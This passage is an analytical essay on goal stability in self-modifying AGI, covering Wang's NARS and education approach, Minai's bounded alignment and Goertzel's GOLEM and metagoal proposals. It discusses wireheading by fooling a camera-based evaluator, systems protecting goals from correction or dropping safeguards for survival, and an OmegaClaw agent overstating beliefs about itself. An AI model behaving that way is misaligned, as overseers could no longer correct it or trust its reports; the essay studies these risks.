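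This argument is convincing against checking every goal for consistency with every other, but much less so against protecting one rule. The robot already had some evidence that parcels on the hatch block an exit, and its designers could have made it reject any plan for which it had such evidence, however many goals favoured the plan. The robot would then refuse some harmless requests, but it could still derive new goals and learn new skills. The designers could also record which goals came from the exit rule without recording the ancestry of every goal.

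In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang (2012) agrees with Omohundro that capable systems are very likely to derive goals such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. But he says everyone has goals that would be dangerous if pursued at all costs, and the solution is to stop such a goal from becoming dominant rather than to stop it from forming.

The way NARS adds up evidence makes this harder. A spare battery would help the robot with almost everything it does, so almost every goal would add evidence for getting one. If ten goals each contributed as much as the exit rule contributed to the empty hall, the desire for batteries would rest on 43 units of evidence, compared with nine for the exit rule itself. Goals that are useful for many purposes are therefore the most likely to dominate, unless other goals supply evidence against them or the designers limit how much evidence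 any derived goal can collect.

### Teaching a system what not to do

Education also depends on whether the learner can represent the lesson. NARS researchers have usually expressed "avoid X" as the goal "not X". *Anti-Goal Reasoning* shows that this can make the system do what causes X. Xu's example involves a light, a button and pain, but the same problem can arise when a robot rearranges furniture. Suppose that rearranging leaves every exit clear nine times out of ten, but blocks an exit seven times out of ten when visitors are staying. Given the goal "no blocked exit", the robot concludes from the overall pattern that rearranging is a way to achieve its goal, and starts moving furniture needlessly. It may continue when there are visitors, because the 0.9 frequency of clear exits overall is higher than the 0.7 frequency of blocked exits during visits.

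Xu proposes a separate kind of sentence, the anti-goal. Evidence that an action leads to an anti-goal counts against the action, but the absence of harm afterwards doesn't count in its favour. To learn that an action prevents harm, the system has to compare what happens with and without it. Xu tried this on a minimal system in four situations: acting to get food, holding back to avoid pain, acting to prevent pain, and holding back to avoid losing food. Each run lasted 160 cycles. The system sampled both pressing and not pressing during the first 80, and then behaved as intended in all four situations.

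A world with one light and one button is much simpler than a house, and most of the pain occurred while the system was still experimenting. A robot cannot learn to prevent fires by letting some happen. The paper also shows a limit to education that Wang recognises in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, where he writes that education usually cannot make up for an innate defect in a system's intelligence. If the robot turns "never block an exit" into a reason to move furniture, teaching it the rule more often will make the problem worse.

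### How a lesson competes with experience

In Wang's plan, a system starts with a core reasoning program that never changes. Designers add the operations that the system can perform and, if they like, an initial memory. During "education time", the system studies chosen material or deals only with a tutor. Once it is mature enough, it enters "exploration time" and learns from whatever it encounters, although the two periods can overlap. NARS therefore rewrites its knowledge, goals and skills, but not its core program.

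Wang considers this core morally neutral. It will work for any goals, so a system has to be taught to be friendly. The teaching could include goals in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and much more detailed rules. Later, the society around the system would continue teaching it by encouraging some of its goals and discouraging others.

A lesson is only more evidence, however. Wang says that a system confident enough in its own opinion will keep it even when it conflicts with common knowledge, and will communicate and cooperate less well as a result. Suppose the robot has seen nine people leave the house without using the cellar hatch, and takes each as evidence that the hatch is not an exit. If the owner denies this and the robot accepts the denial with confidence 0.9, the denial counts for as much as the nine observations and balances them evenly. After 99 observations, the same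 denial would lower the frequency only to 0.92, and the robot would need eleven independent denials to reach an even balance.

Early teaching is therefore far more effective than late correction. This is a good reason to take education seriously, but it also means that trying to correct the robot in its eighth year may not work. Designers could give more weight to what an owner says, but then they would be relying on design again, and they would have to decide whose statements get that weight.

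### The argument of *Safe Baby AGI*

*Safe Baby AGI*, a short paper by Bieger, Thórisson and Wang for the 2015 AGI conference, uses this view to argue against slowing AGI research until theorists can guarantee safety. They reason that any real AGI will have limited knowledge and resources, so it will make mistakes. Its behaviour will depend on its design and on its experience, which nobody can foresee. Even someone with the full source code could not predict its behaviour in the medium to long term, so mathematical guarantees of its safety are impossible.

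The last step goes too far, because unpredictable experience doesn't rule out guarantees that hold for every possible experience. Nobody can predict what a bank's customers will do, but programmers can still prove that the bank's software never records a withdrawal larger than the balance, because the proof covers every possible sequence of requests. In the same way, a limit such as a mechanical stop on the robot's base holds whatever the robot has learned and whatever its goals are.

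Wang tends to treat restricting a system as all or nothing. In 2012 he wrote that if designers fixed a system's goals, knowledge and resources, they might guarantee its safety, but it would be no more intelligent than an ordinary computer. But designers can fix one part of a system and let the rest change, as Wang does by keeping the core of NARS the same throughout its life.

The lack of a guarantee is also a poor reason to prefer education to design. Wang concedes that nobody can fully control the experience of a complicated system, so education has no guarantee either. This doesn't make built-in safeguards pointless any more than it makes education pointless.

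The second part of the argument is that a new AGI will be harmless because it will have no experience and only the resources people give it. It won't be able to charm its keepers or hide its abilities, as a superintelligent system might. Bieger and colleagues think it should be easy to see whether such a system is radically improving itself, gathering resources or learning dangerous skills. They say that even in the boldest predictions, a system does not go from harmless to threatening in a single step. People will therefore have a chance to intervene, they argue, and should let the system develop only as far as they are comfortable with.

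This seems right for a NARS that starts with an empty memory. But Wang also points out that once one system has had a proper education, its owners can copy its memory into another and skip the education. This would save years of teaching, but the second system would have no infancy, when mistakes are easy to spot, and it would inherit any mistakes in the first system's education. Bieger and colleagues themselves say that a young system could change quickly once it can read and has access to the internet.

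They also doubt that an AGI would set out to destroy humanity. A system with limited resources and many goals might never think of it, or might see people as partners. It would also know that it could fail, and that more powerful AIs might be waiting for it to reveal its intentions. These considerations make an early attack less likely, but the deterrent weakens as the system grows stronger, and it doesn't apply to the robot that blocks the cellar hatch, which has no hostile plan.

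The remaining option is education. Caretakers could emphasise peaceful ways of achieving goals, teach the risks of aggression and the value of relationships, and lead the system through stages of moral development. Bieger and colleagues add that an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it has never had or trained in. That is less reassuring for a system designed to acquire new skills, because a robot that learns to free a stuck drawer with a screwdriver has also learned much of what it needs to force the medicine cabinet.

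The paper reports no experiment in which anyone taught a system values, but Wang has kept to its conclusion. As of February 2026, he still summed it up in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* as "Education is the most important way to make AGI safe".

### The exchange with Muehlhauser

Three years before *Safe Baby AGI*, Wang had defended the same position against Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Muehlhauser (2012) proposed speeding up research on AI safety and slowing research on AI capabilities. Wang objected that nobody can design a safe AI, just as nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He also thought safety research could not come before capabilities research, because people would have to learn how to educate an AGI mostly by dealing with young ones, much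 as they learn to bring up children.

Muehlhauser wasn't sure that he and Wang disagreed about teaching, since the approach he favoured also involved a machine that learns human values. He did not accept that safety research had to wait, because one can study what people want, for example, before anyone has built an AGI. He also asked whether Wang would recommend making bird flu deadlier on the grounds that more research brings more safety. Wang replied that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down. His reply did not address the bird flu comparison, and it looks weaker now that AI companies sometimes delay work for safety reasons.

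Wang and Muehlhauser disagreed mainly about goals. Wang thought it wrong to assume that a system's original goals would always dominate its decisions. Muehlhauser accepted that an AGI's instrumental goals, the ones it adopts as means, would change with experience. But he expected an advanced AGI to protect its final goals, and quoted Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) on why an agent has reason to keep them. Wang closed the exchange the next day without answering this point.

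Bostrom and Wang were describing different kinds of machine. Bostrom's argument applies to an agent that judges its own future by a lasting set of final goals. NARS has no goals marked as final, and an original goal can be overridden like any other. But NARS could still reason that if it dropped the goal of an empty hall, the hall would fill up, and so derive the goal of keeping that goal. The robot would then be protecting a goal from change, as Bostrom worried, and the goal would be an alienated one, as Wang worried, possibly at the expense of the exit rule.

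Wang also raised two problems that a stable goal would not solve. People rarely agree on anything, so it is unclear who would specify the goal. And a system with good goals can still do damage out of ignorance when it meets something new. Muehlhauser granted that nobody could predict such a system's exact behaviour, but thought that with enough knowledge and resources it would predictably achieve its final goals, such as finishing *Super Mario Bros* in 30 minutes if that were its only goal. That confidence is reasonable for a video game with fixed rules, but much less reasonable for a household.

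### What a child brings to its lessons

Readers of the dialogue questioned the comparison with children. One argued that people are bad at bringing up children, many of whom turn out badly, and that an AGI would lack the predictable drives and physical limits that make most adults sociable and wary of authority. Another replied that developers could build in such drives and, unlike parents, could read the machine's thoughts, copy the versions that turn out well and raise them in a controlled virtual world. A third said that most children grow up to be average people, not tyrants, which prompted the question of how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

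The first objection is serious for NARS. A child who hears "don't hit your sister" usually already cares whether its parents are angry, dislikes pain and has some tendency to feel for others, which gives it reasons to follow the lesson. Hahm and colleagues report that every new NARS starts with no goals. The robot can learn that people disapprove of blocked exits, but this gives it no reason to keep exits clear unless it already has a goal that disapproval would frustrate. Its teachers can enter that goal directly, but then, like Wang, they are supplying an original goal that may later lose its influence.

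A child's dispositions also persist after the lessons stop. Hunger returns every day whatever a person has learned, and for most people so does the wish for company. Wang notes that some goals recur in this way, so a designer could make the exit rule recur every morning with fresh evidence. The second reader was therefore right that developers can supply what a child inherits, but this means that a good education depends on a good design. Wang says that a friendly child is usually the product of education and not of bioengineering, but evolution had already shaped the child's dispositions before any parent began to teach.

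### Minai's weaker standard

Ali Minai, an electrical engineer at the University of Cincinnati, gives the innate part a larger role. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), he argues that the hope of perfect alignment misunderstands general intelligence. A useful robot attendant in a nursing home would need autonomy, creativity, its own motivation and lifelong learning, or it would constantly have to ask for instructions. But the same abilities would let it deceive, disobey and do harm. Its values could also change with experience, and any "factory settings" for good behaviour might wear away.

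The argument from abilities shows only that such a robot could misbehave, just as most nurses could poison a patient but very few do. Minai's case therefore rests mainly on the claim that the robot's values would keep changing in an environment nobody can predict. This is close to Wang's argument and, like it, leaves open whether partial guarantees are possible.

He proposes bounded alignment instead of perfect alignment, by analogy with the bounded rationality of agents that act on limited information. The agent's behaviour should be "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal – for almost all humans" it affects. He expects no more of an AGI than of well-behaved people and trained animals.

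This is a realistic description of how people judge one another, but it is too loose to serve as a safety standard on its own. If the household robot does 50 things a day for ten years and 99.9 per cent of them are acceptable, it will still do about 180 unacceptable things. Under this standard, a blocked fire exit also counts the same as a scratched floor. People apply a stricter rule to each other where lives are at stake. Hospitals, for example, lock their medicine cabinets even though their staff are almost always honest.

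Minai's practical proposals are more demanding than his definition. He wants AGI agents to be similar enough to animals that they and people can understand each other. He also wants them to have innate traits that make them easier to align, possibly including immutable features that limit or expose misalignment before it becomes dangerous. And he wants them to learn values in stages from the beginning, as children do. He compares the usual practice of training a capable model first and correcting its behaviour afterwards to civilising an adult raised by wolves. The machine-learning researchers Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, which calls for developers to build alignment into a model's development from the start. Experiments are needed to test whether values taught this way carry over better to new situations.

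Minai admits that even deep alignment may fail under stress or bad influence, as it does in people. He expects very large numbers of independent agents beyond human supervision, and thinks kill switches would be futile and counterproductive. He concludes that people must either live with the risk or hope that true AGI never arrives. The early lessons are therefore very important, and he wants them to go so deep that the agent would find it intolerable to violate or erase them. A robot brought up this way might keep the exit rule for life, but if its teachers had left the cellar hatch off the list of exits, it might keep that mistake just as firmly.

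## Goertzel: goals about how goals may change

Minai relies on early lessons to keep an agent's values in place. Ben Goertzel has worked since 2008 on the related idea of having the system itself manage its goals. He would give it a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. The household robot might have the ordinary goal of keeping every exit clear and the metagoal of revising its goals only in small steps. The metagoal would still govern changes to the ordinary goal after the robot had rewritten most of its own code.

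### From goal drift to GOLEM

Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, used the term goal drift for what happens when a system revises its code many times, each time for a good reason, and unintended side effects change its top-level goals. He treated self-modification as an operation that a system repeatedly applies to itself, and looked for conditions under which its goals would survive the repetition. He warned that his equations did not prove anything.

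A commenter raised an objection that also applies to Goertzel's later proposals. A system that wants to be helpful normally has a reason to stay helpful, because that is the best way to get helpful things done. An extra goal of preserving its goals would take resources away from helping. It would make a difference only when the system could do more good by giving up its original goal, and it is unclear why the system should keep that goal then. One answer is that the system might be wrong about being in such a situation. The extra goal would help protect it against a bad argument for changing, which may justify the resources used.

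Goertzel's next attempt put the protection into the architecture. Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, took the title from a friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep reminding it of its original goals. Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, presented a fuller version, the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture. It is a frame that can go around many kinds of AI system, including OpenCog, and it has eight parts:

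- The Goal Evaluator is the parent. It takes a possible future world, including the state of the system's own programs, and scores how well that world fulfils the goal.
- The Historical Repository stores the system's past states and actions, and what it knew about its surroundings.
- The Operating Program controls what the system does now.
- The Predictor estimates how likely a given operating program is to lead to a given world.
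- The Searcher looks through possible programs for ones that do well on whatever measure it receives.
- The Tester checks how well a candidate Predictor would have forecast the events in the Repository.
- The Memory Manager handles the system's memory.
- The Metaprogram uses the Searcher to find better versions of the other programs, and divides computing time among these searches.

The system can replace most of these parts with better ones as it learns. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) lists the parts that may stay fixed: the Metaprogram, the Tester, the Goal Evaluator and the structure of the Repository.

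Suppose GOLEM runs the household robot. Its operating program carries chairs to a cupboard one at a time, and the Searcher finds a faster program that stacks them in the hall first. The Predictor estimates what each program would lead to, and the Goal Evaluator scores the outcomes. With invented numbers, the comparison looks like this:

| Outcome | Score | Current program | Faster program |
|---|---|---|---|
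| Exits clear, house ready | 1 | 60% | 96% |
| Exits clear, house not ready | 0.7 | 39% | 0% |
| An exit blocked | 0 | 1% | 4% |
| Expected score | | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The Metaprogram installs the faster program, although it is four times as likely to block an exit. If the Goal Evaluator gave a blocked exit a score of −10, the expected score would be 0.77 for the current program and 0.56 for the faster one, so the robot would keep the current program. The same loop improves the tools. A new Predictor replaces the old one if the Tester finds that it would have predicted past events more accurately, and a new Searcher replaces the old one if it finds programs that the Predictor rates more highly.

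Goertzel calls a system steadfast if it keeps its initial goals while its intelligence improves radically. His argument that GOLEM would be steadfast depends on making the preservation of the architecture part of the goal:

1. The Metaprogram installs only programs that it expects to serve the goal.
2. A program that tampered with the Goal Evaluator or the Metaprogram would lead to worlds that the Goal Evaluator scores badly.
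3. The Metaprogram therefore rejects it, and the same fixed parts judge the next candidate by the same goal.

In 2010 Goertzel conjectured that someone could prove this by assuming that the Goal Evaluator does its job correctly and that nobody interferes with the hardware. He completed only part of a proof. The 2014 article offers what its abstract calls "an informal but careful argument".

The argument also depends on accurate predictions, and searching makes prediction errors worse. Suppose the Searcher examines 10,000 programs that all deserve a score of 0.8, and the Predictor's independent errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest predicted score will be about 0.99, only because the Predictor overestimated that program the most. A program that would damage the Goal Evaluator could be chosen for the same reason. The Tester gives limited protection because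 it can check predictions only against what has already happened.

A reader wanted proof that such a system would not "wirehead" itself, which means getting a high score without achieving the goal. Goertzel replied that it could do so only by changing its architecture or its Goal Evaluator, so a proof that these stay the same would be enough. But the robot could get a high score without changing either, by taping a photograph of an empty doorway over its camera. The same trick would work with a Gödel machine. The Repository contains what the camera recorded, so a Predictor that forecasts the camera's picture would pass the Tester as easily as one that forecasts the state of the doorway.

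Goertzel thought it was probably easier to preserve a formally defined goal than to build a Goal Evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes while keeping to its spirit. If another GOLEM supplied the evaluator's goals, that GOLEM would need an evaluator too, and the series would have to end with something other than a GOLEM, such as a person or fixed code. He suggested pooling the judgements of many people. But living with a superhuman AI would change what people want, so he did not expect such a system to stay consistent with today's human goals forever.

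GOLEM resembles the Gödel machine but uses estimates instead of proofs. Goertzel considered the Gödel machine "obviously infeasible" and said his own design could use ordinary program-search methods. He admitted that he did not know how strong the assumptions about those methods would have to be to prove an interesting theorem.

### Goals that replace themselves

In a 2020 blog post, Goertzel considered a system that is supposed to improve its goals. Under its starting goal, G, the system should work towards a world in which all sentient beings experience growth, joy and choice. It should also replace G with a better version in the same spirit and pursue that. Each new version contains the same instruction, which produces a series G, G1, G2 and so on. In principle each goal keeps the spirit of the one before it, but small errors could accumulate until the latest goal has little in common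 with the first.

He asked whether neighbouring goals in the series might eventually become almost identical. He used a form of set theory in which a set can contain itself to sketch a limit for the series, which would be a goal whose improved version is the same goal. He found it plausible that the series approaches this limit, but did not prove it.

His illustration was the Koch snowflake, which starts as a triangle and grows a smaller triangle on every edge at each step. If the first triangle has an area of 1, the first step adds 1/3, and each later step adds 4/9 as much as the one before. By the hundredth step the change is far too small to see. But the finished snowflake has an area of 1.6 and looks nothing like a triangle.

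The same would be true of the goals. A system far along the series could be confident that its next improvement would change little. An AGI with human-like goals would be near the beginning, where the changes are large. Goertzel wrote that there was "no known reason (so far)" to think it would avoid radical drift. He had hoped to prove a much more comforting conclusion for GOLEM.

In their 2023 paper on Hyperon, Goertzel and colleagues use GOLEM to illustrate how a future Hyperon might revise its own source code, and say that nobody understands well how goals would evolve in such a system. Some theorists expect megalomania or wireheading, but Goertzel remained optimistic. His intuition is that if these systems tend towards anything, it is more likely to be compassion, though the paper offers no further evidence for this.

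### The basic metagoal

By December 2024, Goertzel had given up on unchangeable parts, which he expected an advanced system to get around. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) instead proposes building the protection into the system's own motivation. He thinks it would be foolish to expect to control advanced self-modifying AI, and hopes only to make some paths of development more likely than others.

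The basic metagoal tells the system to make each change in its goals smaller than the last:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) ≤ c · d(G(t), G(t−N))

Here G(t) is the system's set of goals at time t, and N is the interval between comparisons. The function d measures the distance between two sets of goals, and c is a number below 1. The system spends most of its effort on its ordinary goals and some of it on the metagoal.

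Suppose the exit rule requires a clear path 90 cm wide, d measures changes in that width, and c is 0.9. If the robot's first revision takes off 1 cm, the second may take off at most 0.9 cm, the third 0.81 cm, and so on. When the first step has size d₀, the total drift can never exceed

d₀ + c·d₀ + c²·d₀ + … = d₀ / (1 − c)

The formula gives the snowflake's growth as 1/3 divided by 5/9, or 0.6. For the robot, a first step of 1 cm permits a total drift of 10 cm, which leaves a path of 80 cm. A first step of 5 cm permits a drift of 50 cm and leaves 40 cm, too narrow for most people to use in a hurry. The robot would have obeyed the metagoal at every step. How far goals can drift depends on the size of the first change, which the metagoal does not limit.

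The bound also assumes that nothing else disturbs the goals. Goertzel expects constant disturbance from the environment and from the system's own thinking, and predicts that changes will shrink to a small, steady "tremor". If noise adds up to ε to every step, the steps can settle at a size of

ε / (1 − c)

With c at 0.9 and noise of 0.1 cm, that is 1 cm per revision, so the steps in the example never have to shrink. If every step narrowed the path, 90 revisions would remove it, which would take less than two years at one revision a week. If each step were equally likely to widen or narrow the path, the typical drift after 90 revisions would be about 9.5 cm and would keep growing.

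Goertzel compares the system to a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring that moves through oil while something keeps knocking it. The oil slows the weight, and the spring pulls it back to where it started. His metagoal acts only like the oil, because it compares each change with the previous one and never with the original goal. Designers could add something like the spring by requiring every new set of goals to stay within a fixed distance of the first. They would then have to protect the original goals and the way of measuring distance, which brings back the fixed parts that Goertzel wanted to avoid.

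### What the contraction theorem requires

Goertzel rests his case for stability on the contraction mapping theorem, which Stefan Banach proved in 1922. A function F is a contraction if it brings every pair of points closer together by at least some fixed factor c below 1:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

According to the theorem, such a function has exactly one fixed point in a space without gaps, that is, one point that F leaves unchanged. Applying F repeatedly from any starting point leads toward it. For example, the function that halves a number and adds 5 has the fixed point 10. Starting from 0, it gives 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, and from 40 it gives 25, 17.5, 13.75 and so on.

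In the metagoals paper, each point is a probability distribution over the system's whole state (its goals, memories and ways of thinking). F turns the distribution for one long period into the distribution for the next. Goertzel argues that F is a contraction on average because the metagoal keeps pulling successive goals together, and goals largely determine the rest of the state. The system should therefore approach a statistical equilibrium in which its general pattern of behaviour no longer changes.

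The argument confuses two comparisons. The metagoal compares one system with its own past, while a contraction has to bring two different systems closer together. For example, a robot's goals might lie on a line from 0 to 10, where 0 means caring only about clear exits and 10 means caring only about tidiness. In each round, the robot moves halfway to whichever end is nearer. A robot that starts at 4 moves to 2, then 1, then 0.5, and one that starts at 6 moves to 8, then 9, then 9.5. Each step is half the size of the last, so both robots satisfy the metagoal, even though the distance between them grows from 2 toward 10.

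Even if F were a contraction, Goertzel would not get the result he wants, because applying a contraction repeatedly leads every starting point to the same fixed point. A robot that began with the goal of blocking exits would end with the same distribution of goals as one that began with the goal of clearing them. To preserve its initial goals, a system needs many possible fixed points and some reason to stay close to the one where it began.

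The paper acknowledges that its proofs are sketches, and gives seven ways in which the argument could fail:

1. The system puts too little effort into the metagoal to offset ordinary drift.
2. The environment disturbs the goals faster than the metagoal can steady them.
3. Rare shocks cause enormous changes, even though most changes are small.
4. The distance measure leaves out something important, such as a change in what the robot counts as an exit.
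5. The system behaves discontinuously, so that a tiny difference in its state leads to a completely different result.
6. The system has several stable sets of goals, or moves among them in cycles or chaotically.
7. Later self-modifications find ways around the metagoal.

The two robots on the line are an example of the sixth failure. The list presents this failure as a complication of real life, but here it arises in about the simplest system possible, one that has no noise and follows the metagoal completely. The fourth and seventh failures are probably the hardest to catch, because the system could measure smaller and smaller changes in its goals while the effects of those goals changed a great deal.

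### Changing the metagoal and the measure

In a second version, the system may also revise its metagoal, as long as these revisions shrink by the same factor c. Goertzel thinks this strengthens the argument, because it stabilizes the metagoal as well as the goals. He writes c as a constant, but c is part of the metagoal, so a system that could revise its whole metagoal could revise c. Suppose it raises c from 0.9 to 0.91, and then makes each later increase as large as the current c allows. Each increase is smaller than the last, but the fifteenth takes c past 1, and the metagoal then permits changes to grow.

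The third version also lets the system change the distance measure, since a more intelligent system should be better at judging whether two goals are alike. The system then has to use its current measure to judge how far the next one differs from it. To analyse this, Goertzel imagines an outside "super-metric" that never changes, and assumes that changes which shrink by the system's own measure also shrink by the super-metric. This assumption can fail if, for example, the robot's measure has gradually shifted to give changes to the exit rule a tenth of their former weight. Suppose the robot's last revision altered the dusting schedule by 1 unit. With c at 0.9, the next may alter the exit rule by 9 units on the original scale, which the robot now counts as 0.9.

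### A speed limit for goals

Goertzel sometimes wants goals to change. A robot whose household has changed completely may need new ones, and he thinks growth into new forms is part of any open-ended intelligence. For such cases he proposes moderated goal evolution, in which goals may keep changing but only at a modest pace.

One version again uses shrinking steps. The designers set a target for how much the system's goals may vary over a period. The system estimates the most its goals could plausibly have varied, and brings that maximum closer to the target with each step. Once the maximum reaches the target, the goals can keep changing at that rate indefinitely.

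Another version limits each change to a fixed size k and relies on a theorem that Juliusz Schauder published in 1930. It says that a function from a set to itself has a fixed point if the function is continuous and the set is non-empty, convex and compact. For a self-modifying system, Goertzel interprets the conditions like this:

- Continuity means that small changes in the system's goals lead to small changes in how it will probably behave.
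- Convexity means that a blend of two workable patterns of behaviour is also workable.
- Compactness means that some finite set of template states comes close to everything the system might become, as it might if its hardware were limited.

The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Goertzel therefore turns to approximate methods, which divide the possibilities into regions, test points in each and search the most promising regions more finely. The system would similarly simulate many altered versions of itself, using machine learning to guide the search. He expects this to suit "rich-resources minds" with far more computing power than people or early AGIs have.

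Goertzel argues that this metagoal would discourage a system from becoming too complicated to analyse, because the system must understand itself to search its own possible futures. This side effect is attractive, but it only makes the system comprehensible to itself. Its owners might still be unable to follow what it was doing.

Schauder's theorem is also a weaker guarantee of stability than the contraction theorem, because it does not show that repeating the function leads to a fixed point. Finding one therefore depends on the search. Even when the distribution over goals is fixed, the robot's own goals can keep changing. For example, a robot might have twelve possible sets of goals arranged like the hours on a clock, with "keep exits clear" at twelve and "block exits" at six. Each round, it moves forward one hour. If it is equally likely to be at any hour now, it will be equally likely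 to be at any hour after the next round, so the distribution never changes. Each step is small, but after six rounds a robot that started at twelve has the opposite goal.

A slow change is still safer than a sudden one if people are watching and can step in, because they have more time to notice it. Limiting the speed of change helps less if nobody checks, or if each year's change looks reasonable compared with the year before.

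Goertzel expects real systems to use a hybrid, letting goals evolve when this seems safe and falling back on stability when they lack the resources or the situation is too uncertain. If a system's ordinary goals stayed badly unsatisfied for a long time, it would lean towards changing them even if the formal conditions weren't met. If its survival or growth seemed impossible otherwise, it could set both kinds of metagoal aside and enter "more adventurous self-modification".

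These exceptions weaken the protection when the robot is having the most trouble meeting its goals. In a crowded house, where it kept failing both to keep the exits clear and to find room for the furniture, the metagoal would push it towards adopting new goals. Anyone who wanted to change the exit rule could do so by making it impossible to follow.

### The debate with Liron Shapira

Goertzel made more cautious claims about stable goals in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*. He said he had convinced himself mathematically that a beneficial superintelligence with the right architecture would very probably keep its goals as it modified itself, but he had not found a way to prove this for a system only about as intelligent as a person. He worries most about this human-level stage, though he expects it to last only months.

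His reason was that a superintelligence could simulate the relevant part of the world before changing its code and check whether the change would violate its goals. A weaker system cannot do this, and the mathematics is also messier for small systems. He thought the main obstacle to a proof was the lack of a workable formal model of the human world. Until someone builds one, an early AGI could still reason about each change as well as it can and test it in a sandbox before adopting it.

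More computing power may help less than Goertzel suggests, because Fallenstein and Soares's Vingean principle, that a system cannot fully predict a smarter successor, applies to a superintelligence as much as to a household robot. Simulation would work best for modest changes, where the new version behaves much like the old one.

Shapira agreed that goals would probably become stable eventually, but objected that the first, still unstable versions might settle on something horrible for people. If a system wrote a successor without the properties its makers wanted, the makers might find out only when the successor was superintelligent too. Goertzel did not dispute this. He said the work needed to formalise the problem was not getting done because the money was going to copies of ChatGPT and to military robots.

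They disagreed more about the starting point. Shapira thought it would be hard to put care for people at the centre of an AI's goals. Goertzel compared it to raising children, and said he had managed that with his own three, who are now adults. When Shapira pointed out that nobody can tell how much of a child's compassion is innate, Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is innate and said engineers would have to design an AI with the same capacity. He compared this to a major engineering project such as building a bridge. Unlike a bridge, however, a self-modifying AI could change its own design after it was built.

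Shapira also raised the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goals. Goertzel thought this was probably true in principle but called it misleading, because people will build particular systems rather than pick minds at random. He wanted to start an AGI inside a "basin" of compassionate goals, from which it would converge on something good. He admitted that he had tried and failed to convince himself that an AGI with nasty goals would become compassionate.

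If good and bad systems end up in different places, no single contraction governs them all, and the theorem can apply only inside each basin. Goertzel would then have to show that an early AGI starts in the right basin and that no self-modification moves it into another. Shapira's worry about the first versions is that these conditions may not hold.

Another of Goertzel's answers fits badly with his own proposal. Shapira argued that increasingly capable agents will get the outcomes they choose, so conflicts between their goals and ours will matter more. Goertzel called this view childish, and doubted that a superintelligence would be concerned with achieving goals at all. If he is right, it is hard to see why a metagoal would still guide a superintelligence.

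### OmegaClaw and goals that grow back

Goertzel and his colleagues can now try some of these ideas on OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a large language model with Hyperon's symbolic memory. Its control program began as a few hundred lines of MeTTa, which the agent can rewrite while it talks to someone. In the debate, Goertzel said that the agent sometimes misunderstood what people wanted, and now and then changed its code so badly that it stopped working, so his team had it test changes on a clone first. This test catches changes that break the agent immediately, but it could easily miss a slow drift in the agent's goals. At the time of the debate, the agent did not have a sophisticated goal system, but Goertzel expected to add one by the end of the summer.

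Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, describe such a goal system for agents that mainly talk. It builds on MetaMo, an earlier framework that requires the agent's motivation to behave like a contraction with some noise. MetaMo balances two "overgoals", one for staying the same and one for growing. They control a governor that limits how far the agent's state moves in each round:

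new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × proposed state

The desire to stay the same lowers α, and the desire to grow raises it. If α is 0.1 and the proposal doesn't change, the agent moves 90 per cent of the way to it in 22 rounds, so the governor slows a change of goals but doesn't prevent it.

The proposed method for choosing actions is meant to give safety objections something like a veto. For each goal, the agent multiplies an action's score by one minus the strength of any objection, so a total objection brings that score to zero. But the agent then adds up the scores for all its goals, so a high score on one goal can outweigh a zero on another. Suppose a robot using this method gives its goals equal weight. Putting a chair by the front door scores 0.9 for welcoming visitors and 0 for keeping exits clear, while leaving it in the dining room scores 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 0.9 and 0.8,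 so the robot puts the chair by the door and blocks the exit. To give objections a real veto, the agent would have to multiply the total score, rather than the score for one goal, by one minus the objection's strength.

Mikeda and Goertzel say they present neither a complete implementation nor a fully validated theory. They have not finished connecting the agent's action scoring to MetaMo's contraction condition. However, *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, a notice on the Hyperon forum, points developers to public code and documentation.

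An episode with an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick shows why self-measurement could be a weak point. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes how the agent recorded seven beliefs about itself as honestly as it could. A colleague then challenged them and found that some were inflated. The agent said five were inflated in one message and two in another, but in both accounts its own audit had missed them. It later wrote code to run regular checks across different parts of its memory, but that code was not yet running in its main loop. This anecdote was about honesty and did not test a metagoal, but a metagoal depends on the system measuring its own goals correctly. An agent with similar blind spots could report a small change in its goals when the real change was large.

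In July 2026, in *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel proposed a stronger kind of stability, in which a system restores a goal it has lost. He asks what would happen if someone deleted the sentence that states a system's goal. In most present AI systems, he argues, the goal would be gone. A person who lost the part of the brain that held the goal of honesty would probably regain the goal, because memories, habits and relationships would rebuild it. He says that a system possesses a goal if its ordinary thinking would restore both the goal and the goal's control over behaviour.

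The theory measures how far the system is from securely having its goal. Damage and deliberate changes increase this distance, and repair reduces it. Suppose each round of changes adds at most 1 unit, and repair then halves the total distance. The distance can never exceed 2 units, even after thousands of rounds. The formula is the same as for noisy steps, 1/(1 − 0.5), but here it limits the distance from the original goal, not just the size of the latest step. If repair doesn't keep up with the damage and changes, the system can lose its goal even though each change looks harmless. The system should therefore check how well it has recovered before it accepts another change.

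Unlike most of Goertzel's earlier arguments, this one leads directly to an experiment. Researchers could copy an agent into a sandbox, delete its statement of a goal or some of the memories behind it, and time the recovery. They could then predict how the agent would recover from kinds of damage they had not tried. Goertzel wrote that the agents could already be tested this way, but the experiments had not yet been run. He also noted that repair competes with other work for computing resources, so an attacker could deprive repair of these resources without touching the goal. He wants designers to guarantee repair a minimum supply.

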